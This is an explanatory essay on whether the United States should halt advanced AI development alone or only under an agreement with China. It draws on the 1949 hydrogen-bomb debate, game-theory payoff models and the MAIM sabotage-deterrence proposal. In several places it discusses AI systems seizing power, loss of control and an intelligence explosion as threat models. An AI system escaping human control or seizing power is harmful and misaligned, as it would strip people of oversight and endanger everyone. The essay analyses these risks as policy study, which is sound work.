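# Stopping Dangerous AI Development Alone or Starting with an International Agreement

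## What stopping first means, and who proposes it

Some researchers, campaigners and politicians believe that developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe and that governments should halt it. They disagree about how a halt could begin. The United States leads in AI, followed by China. Washington could order American companies to stop their large training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models) now and hope that China does the same. Or it could let the companies continue and offer to stop them once China agrees to stop too. The first option is a unilateral suspension, in which a state halts its own work on a dangerous technology without waiting for others to promise the same. People who take the agreement-first position think states should halt only together, under terms negotiated beforehand.

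The catastrophe they have in mind usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably follow its makers' intentions, which researchers call the alignment problem. They fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. Governments also fear that a rival will build superintelligence first. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner of this race might gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance", and the country in second place might be annihilated in a war. The commentary concludes that the United States and China would both probably be better off if they could call off the race.

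On the usual account, governments race anyway because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government ranks the outcomes from best to worst in this order: it builds the technology alone, neither builds it, both build it, the rival builds it alone. If China stops, the United States does better by racing, and if China races, the United States must race too or get its worst outcome. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. A government that stops alone gets its worst outcome and gives its rival no reason to stop. The argument depends on the ranking, though, and critics of the race dispute that this ranking fits a technology that might kill its builder.

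### Four features of a halt

Proposals for a "pause" differ widely in what stops, for how long, whether the state can undo the stop, and whether continuing it depends on what others do.

The best-known proposal, an open letter from March 2023, asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, for six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research and products already on the market could continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that a moratorium on large training runs had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exception for governments or militaries. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would instead outlaw the construction of additional AI computing power in the United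 States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Companies could still train new models in the data centres they already have.

These choices affect how easily a state can reverse its decision to stop. A government can lift a ban on training runs with an order, and companies that still have their chips and staff could resume quickly. But it cannot quickly replace data centres that were never built or bring back researchers who moved abroad. Easy reversal protects the state that stops, since it can start again if its rival continues, but it also gives the rival reason to doubt that the halt will last. A contributor to the 2023 debate around *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that a halt announced by one country "is not credible without assurances" and favours the least responsible actors.

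A unilateral suspension can be conditional. A government might stop today and announce that it will resume in a year unless its rival has stopped by then. The suspension is still unilateral because the government can start it without anyone else's consent, even though its continuation depends on the rival. Under agreement first, the start also depends on others.

Stopping first is easily confused with a slowdown, a company's pause or a treaty. A slowdown reduces the speed of development without stopping it. For example, in July 2026 thousands of AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in a letter quoted by the Washington Free Beacon. A company's pause binds only that company and leaves its domestic competitors free to continue. A treaty binds several states at once and normally includes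 verification, which lets each party check that the others comply.

### The case for agreement first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most prominent advocates of a worldwide halt, and they do not ask any country to halt alone. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that countries should declare themselves willing to halt if enough other major powers do, so that none has to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". On the book's website, under *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they explain why they expect such a treaty to hold. They argue that people who predict cheating imagine leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, odds that some government might accept. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would sign and help enforce a ban out of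 fear for their own lives. They want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force to deal with leaders who did not understand it.

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a halt by the leading country alone is "most likely insufficient", because alignment may take years to solve and the country in second place would catch up and then continue as before. The team therefore wants a coalition built around the United States and China that includes countries that control parts of the chip supply, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. It criticizes a lone halt as inadequate, which is milder than calling it harmful.

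Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, oppose an American ban on new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that the ban would leave other countries, and existing American facilities, able to build dangerous systems. They also argue that restricting the United States alone would weaken it economically and militarily.

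David Krueger, whom Fortune (2026) describes as an AI researcher and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, lays out three steps. First, company leaders agree to a conditional pause, in which each promises to stop if the others do. The United States and China then agree to one, and finally the pause becomes international. Krueger says that no step involves the United States pausing by itself, and that he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down.

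Scott Alexander collected Krueger's remark and others like it in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A Supporter keeps proposing a joint pause with China, and an Opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. The Supporter argues that China has more to gain from a mutual stop because it is behind. The two countries could prepare the monitoring in advance, agree on red lines that would trigger a pause and green lines that would end it, and keep running existing models throughout. At last the Supporter protests, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" Alexander had made much the same point in an earlier post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he estimated that the United States had about ten times China's computing power.

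One reader objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that if China's position gives it a reason to accept a joint pause, then America's position gives it a reason to refuse and keep its lead. Another thought the Supporter should also have considered what happens if Washington asks for one and Beijing declines. Washington would then have to either pause anyway or carry on, and this reader suspected that most advocates of a joint pause would want it to pause anyway.

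### Does anybody want to stop alone?

In Alexander's dialogue, anyone who believes that people are demanding a unilateral pause is challenged to name them. A few names do come up.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, came close to proposing that the United States stop first in 2023. His first choice was a global pause backed by regulation. But he also considered an American law, with broad public support, that would ban training runs above the size of the strongest existing models until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks. He thought this would "probably" be good even with weak enforcement at home and no sign of progress on international enforcement, because it would send a "strong signal" abroad about the seriousness of the threat. He had very low confidence in this judgement, and he thought a halt would be bad if a president imposed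 it by executive order, with spotty enforcement and a successor likely to overturn it. He worried that researchers would move to countries without a ban, and that progress after a temporary stop might be extraordinarily fast, with a more intense international race.

PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, has taken both positions on one page. Alexander quotes PauseAI's *FAQ*, where the group writes that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. He does not quote the group's formal proposal. In its October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) wrote: "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." It singled out the United States, and California in particular, as the home of nearly all the leading companies. In the next paragraph it largely withdrew this, on the grounds that no country can be expected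 to risk its competitive advantage for long while others continue. PauseAI (2026) repeats that argument in the April 2026 edition as the reason for a global pause. In these passages, PauseAI recommends that a country act first but predicts that it will not hold out alone.

The clearest endorsement of stopping first comes from Holly Elmore, founder and executive director of PauseAI US. The organisation's stated aim is an international treaty, according to her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, but speaking for herself in an online discussion, she wrote that unilateral pauses "would make the world safer compared to no pauses". She argues on moral grounds that each actor ought to refrain from advancing dangerous capabilities whatever the others do. She also argues that if American companies stopped, foreign competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate and would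 take longer to reach the same insights.

There is some evidence for this mechanism. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the release of o1 alone had answered competitors' main question, whether the approach worked at scale. A critic in Elmore's discussion agreed that imitation matters but still thought stopping alone would be a mistake. The critic expected the follower to slow down somewhat but still catch up, and thought a close race when AI becomes most dangerous would leave neither side room for caution. One example of fast copying doesn't show which view is right, because that depends on how much the follower could discover without a leader to copy.

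Sanders is harder to place because he is pursuing both domestic restraint and an international deal. He has called on companies to pause, and his bill would restrict computing power in the United States. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* describes an opinion article in which he also asked President Trump and President Xi to agree on an international pause.

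Alexander is therefore right about the main organisations' top demands, but he overgeneralises about what advocates would accept. Elmore prefers a joint pause to a unilateral one, but would take a unilateral pause over none. Karnofsky leaned towards the same view for one kind of law, while Leahy and Alfour do not share it.

Advocates may also get something different from what they ask for. In a dispute recorded in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the policy writer Anton Leicht worries that coalition politics would make a unilateral pause "exceedingly attractive" to politicians, because a verified agreement with other countries is much harder to deliver and many supporters at home would not insist on one. The reply is that the national security establishment would delay a domestic ban until negotiations had begun. Doubters find it odd that a movement could be strong enough to win sixty senators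 but too weak to overcome officials' delays.

### Rejecting both routes

The Washington Free Beacon rejects both a treaty and a unilateral halt. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into being, and four more have acquired them since. The Free Beacon argues that American security guarantees restrained allies and that the treaty did little. It also argues that "Unilateral disarmament does not work", least of all for a country already under cyberattack. Yudkowsky and Soares call the same history a fairly good job of managing proliferation. Whether four new nuclear states in half a century looks like success or failure depends on whether a single breach would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it would be with superintelligence, so the precedent supports their case less than they suggest.

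Dean Ball, another policy writer, has doubts about the joint version in particular. Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reproduces his questions to advocates of a joint pause about what measurable objective the United States and China would have to meet, and who would decide that they had met it. A country that stopped alone would need answers too, but it could choose them without negotiating.

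Senior American officials object that China would keep going. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin dismisses the idea that China would carry on if America slowed down, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

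### Two questions in one

Bessent's sentence combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether stopping alone is good for the state that stops, even if nobody follows. The second is whether its stopping changes what other states do. If the American project were the most likely source of disaster, the United States might be right to stop even if China kept racing. An American halt might also lead China to relax its efforts but still leave the United States worse off.

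Arguments about a lone halt often confuse whether rivals would slow down in response with what the halt would be worth if they didn't. In one online exchange, a defender of slowing down claimed that anyone who thinks a pause by the United States alone would be bad must believe that alignment is basically easy, that foreign developers care little about safety, that they would catch up quickly, and that they would be very unlikely to slow down in response. His opponent denied needing all four beliefs, and he had a point, since someone who thinks alignment is hard might still prefer that the more careful country stay ahead. Only the fourth belief is about the rivals' response, while the other three affect what a halt would be worth without one.

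"Changing what others do" can mean different things. Elmore's mechanism requires no decision in Beijing, because the follower slows when it has nothing to copy. Karnofsky's signal works only if Chinese leaders interpret it correctly, and they might not. Yudkowsky, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, allowed that the policy might start with the United States, but then China would need to see that America was not seeking an advantage. Chinese observers do look for such an advantage. After the American company Anthropic called in June 2026 for laboratories worldwide to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering only days before.

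## The argument that a state need not match a rival's dangerous project

Suppose the United States halts its most advanced AI work and China carries on. Many people assume that Washington would then have to start again. Others reject matching, which means building a dangerous technology because a rival is building it. In their view the halt would be worth keeping even if nobody followed it. Their argument has four premises:

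1. The rival's project endangers the rival too.
2. A copy of it would not protect us.
3. Other means of deterrence or defence would.
4. If we are wrong, we can resume in time.

If copying a rival's dangerous project gave a state no protection, the state could refuse to copy it even without a better defence. Usually a copy would give some protection, so a state that refuses needs other defences to replace it and enough time to change its mind. The project's danger to the rival is a reason to think the rival might stop by itself, but it doesn't show that a copy would be useless.

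American scientists made most of this argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The United States built the bomb anyway, and so did the Soviet Union. Because the dates of their tests are public, one can ask how the United States would have fared if it had waited.

### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Most American atomic scientists had predicted about that interval in 1945. Officials and members of Congress were still surprised, and some of them wanted to respond with a far larger weapon.

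Existing atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The proposed "Super", or hydrogen bomb, would use a fission explosion to ignite fusion, the joining of light atoms. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked a panel of scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the panel. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

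The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme to build one. The committee expected a bomb carried by aircraft to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Once designers had found a way to ignite the fuel, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen.

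The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should bind itself. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified American commitment and signed a majority annex recommending that nobody ever produce the bomb. They wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They thought the country could set an example and put some limits on "the totality of war" by declining to build it.

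Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex that condemned the bomb even more strongly. They wanted the president to declare it wrong on ethical principles and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. According to the main report, the minority wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response, though Fermi and Rabi did not specify what should happen if Moscow refused. The majority favoured an unconditional unilateral suspension, while the minority's position was closer to seeking an international agreement first.

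The obvious objection was that the Soviets might build the hydrogen bomb anyway. The majority replied that an American programme would not deter them from trying, and that if they ever used the bomb, retaliation with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". The majority also thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within ten years. Fermi and Rabi agreed about retaliation and also expected some warning. The committee had explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi thought that other countries could very probably detect such a test, even without inspectors.

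This reasoning relies almost entirely on the claims that a copy would be useless and that existing defences are strong. It relies very little on the danger to the builder. The majority worried about radioactivity from a few very large explosions, but a country could own hydrogen bombs for decades without harming itself.

The advisers also wanted a narrower restraint than the word "never" suggests. In the same report they asked for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and for studies of how to produce more fissionable material. They also supported the "booster", a device in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. These measures strengthened the alternative defence, and booster research would have kept American scientists familiar with fusion in case the government changed its mind. Oppenheimer later testified, in a hearing excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*,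 that the majority had opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort, but had told the Commission their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". He was defending his security clearance, so he had reason to make the advice sound more flexible than it had been.

### Truman's decision and the tests that followed

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviets were bound to get it eventually. As York summarises their case, giving it up would at best turn the United States into a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Galison and Bernstein's *In any light* quotes a 1945 letter to Fermi from Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate. Teller thought that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, and they could only "retard its completion by some years".

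Most of the commissioners sided with their advisers. But in a report included in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they acknowledged that they could not settle the question alone, although they normally decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Department of Defense. President Truman settled it in January 1950 by announcing that the United States would develop the bomb. York lists the tests that followed. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is that of a thousand tons.

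| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first full hydrogen device | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", partly fusion | a few hundred kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen design suited to aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | first full hydrogen bomb | a few megatons |

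The Soviet device of 1953 used a large amount of fission fuel to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel, and York thinks it was probably less powerful than King. It was not a full hydrogen bomb, so the United States reached the full design about three years before the Soviet Union.

York says both governments gave their programmes high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. That fits the committee's prediction that American work would not deter the Soviets. It also makes it unlikely that American restraint would have kept the Soviets from starting.

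### York's case for waiting

York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, examined in 1975 whether following the committee's advice would have been dangerous. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have continued with fission bombs and booster research, as the committee wanted. He then asked when each side would have tested a full hydrogen bomb.

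In what York calls the "worst plausible alternative world", the Soviets would have exploded a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did, and the United States would have begun a crash programme only after detecting the Soviet explosion of August 1953. That programme would have had broader political support than Truman's, experimental results from the booster and much better computers. York estimates that it would have produced a full hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, at worst about five months after the Soviets. He thought a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because countries typically need several years to turn a prototype into a large number of weapons and the United States had more production capacity.

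York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken longer. They had learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. Without that help, he put their first full hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958, well after the American one. He also saw a chance, much less than even, that the delay would have allowed Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms limits than their predecessors, to deal with the weapon by agreement. In any of these cases, the United States would have had its large stock of fission bombs and the 500-kiloton King design. York concluded that the common belief that disaster had been narrowly avoided was "almost surely wrong".

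Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Beria, were determined to have the weapon and would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account counts heavily against the majority's hope of setting an example, but it weakens York's argument about security much less, because York already assumed that the Soviets would continue.

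An essay in The New York Review of Books suggests that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb. If that was the real mistake, Fermi and Rabi had the better proposal, because they wanted to ask Moscow.

York had the advantage of hindsight. His timetable depends on the United States detecting the 1953 test, understanding it and reacting at once, which nobody could guarantee in 1950. The committee also underestimated the Soviets, doubting that they would succeed within a decade when they took about six years. But the United States could have survived that error, because it already had a deterrent and a single Soviet test was far from a usable advantage.

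### Would a state give up dangerous AI for its own sake?

Unlike a hydrogen bomb, an AI system that nobody can control threatens its builder as well as its builder's enemies. The danger to the rival from its own project is therefore central to the argument about AI, though it hardly mattered for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

In an online discussion of the AI race, one participant rejected the assumption that the United States and China would hold back only under an agreement. He argued that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting a company build a system that would take power away from it. Each would therefore forbid such projects at home for its own sake, and the two would then share an interest in stopping everyone else. He thought they had not yet acted because wishful thinking about control had kept them from understanding the danger. Another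 participant expected each country to pause only if it could confirm that the other was pausing too. A third asked why leaders who really believed the system would kill them would base their decision on what the other country did.

Whether leaders would stop a dangerous project without assurances about a rival depends on how sure they are that it would end in disaster. Leaders who are certain need no assurances, but those who see a one-in-five chance of disaster may still want to know what their rival is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind, much as some Americans said during the Cold War that they would rather be dead than Red. A rival that understands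 the danger may therefore continue anyway if it fears defeat more.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a state's own interest. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They begin with the usual prisoner's dilemma and change two of its payoffs. The numbers below are what one state receives in each outcome, and only their order matters.

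| Outcome | Usual account | After counting the risks of a race | After discounting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race because they see at least five routes to catastrophe. AI might seize power, or people might use obedient AI to seize it. A state might start a war to stop its rival from finishing first. Rapid disruptions might add up to a collapse, or competitive pressure might lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. Solving the alignment problem would rule out only an AI takeover, and a race leaves less time to solve it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

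In this argument, racing alone has a lower payoff because it is doubtful that the winner could dominate everyone else. The winner's lead might be too small, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

After both changes, racing is still never worse than abstaining, but it is now better only if the rival races. A state whose rival abstains gets 3 either way, while a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by abstaining. These payoffs therefore give a state some reason not to start a race, but no reason to stay out of one its rival has started.

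Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and they argue that a state that races can cause its rival to race too, by frightening it and convincing it that joint restraint is impossible. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of the payoffs. Including it could reverse the ranking of racing and restraint if the rival races, depending on how much a second racer adds to the risk. Game theorists have worked out numerical thresholds for such choices.

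China may not be racing to build superintelligence, whereas the Soviet nuclear programme did exist in 1950. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. They say they are judging China's public words and conduct. That evidence would reveal little about a secret project, but a government that responds to an imagined project risks creating a real one.

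### If the rival keeps control

The argument is weakest if a rival builds a superintelligence and can control it. If superintelligence brings the military dominance that governments fear, such a rival would win outright and might disarm the other country before it could resume its own project. American atomic bombs remained a deterrent after the Soviets had hydrogen bombs, but Rendall and colleagues report fears that a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or building a perfect missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees and expects countermeasures to keep these deterrents safe.

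Whether copying a rival's dangerous AI system would protect a country depends on how likely loss of control is. If the rival loses control of its system, a second dangerous system protects nobody. If the rival keeps control, a country may need a comparable system to defend itself. Someone can disregard this second case if they think loss of control is almost certain, but not if they think it is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. On that evidence, a government can't assume that a copy would be useless.

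Even if a rival can control the AI it builds, matching its project is not always worthwhile. If the first country to finish dominates at once, a follower gains nothing by matching unless it can overtake the leader. If domination instead requires a wide lead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find plausible, a country can protect itself by staying close. For example, if AI systems could be ranked by level, a country at level 30 might dominate a country at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. They use this to argue that winning the race is worth less than people think. But a state that stops for good remains vulnerable, because a rival that carries on will eventually have the wide lead.

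Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to build a lead and then spend part of it on safety when AI becomes most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might start a war before then. They also see little evidence that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. If it doesn't care, an American system might be no safer than the Chinese one it was supposed to pre-empt.

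Proponents of this argument would rather the United States pursue safety research, alone if necessary, and share the results. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident. Nor does any country benefit if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But the comparison is imperfect, because a better lock did not make Soviet missiles more powerful, whereas a solution to the alignment problem could make a Chinese superintelligence much more useful to China. If the United States had stopped its own project, sharing such a solution would reduce the risk of a catastrophe for both countries but increase the risk of an American defeat.

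Resuming in time would also be harder than in York's alternative worlds. York could rely on a Soviet test being visible and on the Soviets needing years afterwards to build an arsenal. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. They also take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the research that produces their successors and progress becomes very fast. If one began in China, the United States might notice too late. Estimates of catch-up time therefore matter a great deal to anyone considering a lone halt.

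A country that stopped developing dangerous AI could perhaps steal a rival's system instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies cannot currently keep well-resourced states from stealing their models. The country would still need people who could run the stolen system and improve it. This option might not last, since companies are likely to improve their security.

### Threatening to disable the rival's project

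Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argued in 2025 that a state need not match a rival's project or accept it, because it can threaten to disable the project. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, if one country tried to build a superintelligence, others would interfere through covert sabotage or open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres. Because countries would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They think such threats would be cheaper than a race and less likely to fail.

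The proposal would supply the defence that the argument against matching a rival lacks. A state would need only the ability to break a superintelligence that a rival was building, not a superintelligence of its own. The advisers of 1949 had relied on atomic bombs in a similar way, but they meant to punish the use of a hydrogen bomb, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prevent a superintelligence from being built.

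Critics mainly fear that the threats would lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI companies and governments to improve the security of their most important projects, partly by using AI to find and fix weaknesses, which might make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. They note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. Governments would then have only missiles left, and one that mistakenly believed a data centre was training a forbidden system might fire them and set off a nuclear exchange.

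Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would carry out such a threat. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they can imagine it once an intelligence explosion is plainly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. So the threat may be hard to believe while there is still time to negotiate, and believable only when a mistake would be most dangerous.

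Deterrence of this kind also depends on shared beliefs. A government that thinks superintelligence is neither dangerous nor decisive will not expect anyone to attack over it, so it will not hold back. Attacks on data centres also would not stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips, and those improvements may one day let developers do without large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect MAIM to slow AI development for a while at best.

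A state that had stopped its own AI work might also struggle to attack a rival's data centres, because if AI systems guard them, an attacker may need AI of similar quality to break in. The state would then have to keep developing at least its cyber weapons, or else rely on missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or an outright race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They would consider deterrence mainly if there were substantial evidence that an AI catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, was imminent.

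## Game models: when one state's stop changes the other's choice

A government can try to change a rival's choice by threatening its data centres, or it can stop first and hope the rival follows its example. Whether the rival would follow depends mainly on how it ranks the possible outcomes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state likes racing alone best. Suppose instead that each would most like both to hold back, because the technology might kill its builder, but would still rather race than hold back alone. This is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one state, with 3 as the best.

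| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) traces the idea to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined two hunters. They must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a hare.

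If one state stops in a prisoner's dilemma, its rival keeps racing. In an assurance game, the rival stops too, because it gets a payoff of 3 by stopping and 2 by racing. The payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* fall on the border between the two games, because a state whose rival doesn't race gets 3 whether or not it races itself.

Even in an assurance game, a state needs some trust before it holds back. Suppose both states choose at the same time, and one expects the other to hold back with probability t. For that state, holding back is worth 3t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so holding back is better if t is above 0.5.

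Now suppose one state can stop first, and the other can see that it has. If it races, its rival will race too, and it gets 1. If it stops, it gets 3 if its rival follows and 0 if its rival doesn't, so stopping is better if the chance of being followed is above one third. A government that puts this chance at 0.4 should race if both must choose at once, but it should stop if it can go first, because its rival then doesn't have to guess what it will do.

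The rival might still misread the stop. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish "normal" states, which have the preferences of an assurance game, from "bad" ones, which always take the hostile action. They note that even a normal state may mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the stop or taking it for a trick, the first state needs to be about 48 percent confident that the rival is normal, instead of 33 percent. When the same states meet repeatedly, a single misreading can start a long conflict that neither wanted.

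### How bad loss of control must be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before two self-interested states stopped racing to superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses, and then one of them wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer the same cost. Five quantities determine what each state should do:

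- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. If C is 2, a loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- s is the chance that a state that races and wins avoids catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, based on surveys of AI researchers. They assume that a state that pauses and wins always avoids catastrophe.
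- σ is uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it takes. If σ is close to zero, the slightest lead decides the race. If it is large, the race is closer to a coin toss.
- The capability gap is the leader's head start in things like computing power and research.

Let q be a state's chance of losing an even contest, in which both states race or both pause. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much a state gains in speed by cutting corners. A state answers a pause with a pause if

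C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

This example is calculated from their formulas, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2. Two states are equally capable, and one has paused. If the second state also pauses, it wins half the time, so pausing is worth 0.5. If it races, it wins 68 percent of the time, but 15 percent of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls to 0.5 when C reaches 0.76. The table gives this and the other thresholds, including those for a capability gap of 0.2, at which the leader would win an even contest 73 percent of the time.

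| State | Answers a pause with a pause | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, at parity | C of at least 0.76 | C of at least 2.16 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | at any C | C of at least 0.70 |
| Follower, with a gap of 0.2 | C of at least 1.57 | C of at least 3.63 |

At parity, both states race if C is below 0.76, and both pause if it is above 2.16. Between those values they are in an assurance game, and if one state visibly paused first, the other would pause too.

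With a gap of 0.2, a leader considering whether to stop first faces four possibilities:

- If C is below 0.70, stopping first is a mistake. The follower races on, and the leader would have done better to race as well.
- If C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader gains by stopping, but the follower still races. At a C of 1, the leader's average payoff rises from 0.47 to 0.50. Its chance of winning drops from 73 to 56 percent, but the risk of catastrophe drops from 15 percent to under 7.
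- If C is between 1.57 and 3.63, the follower stops if the leader stops and races if the leader races. Only here does the leader's choice change the follower's. The leader also needs no promise beforehand, because stopping would pay even if the follower raced on.
- If C is above 3.63, the follower stops whatever the leader does.

A state with a lead gives up less by stopping, but its lead also makes the follower less likely to respond. A follower that would probably lose a careful race has less to lose by gambling on a reckless one, so its threshold for responding to a pause rises from 0.76 at parity to 1.57 with the gap.

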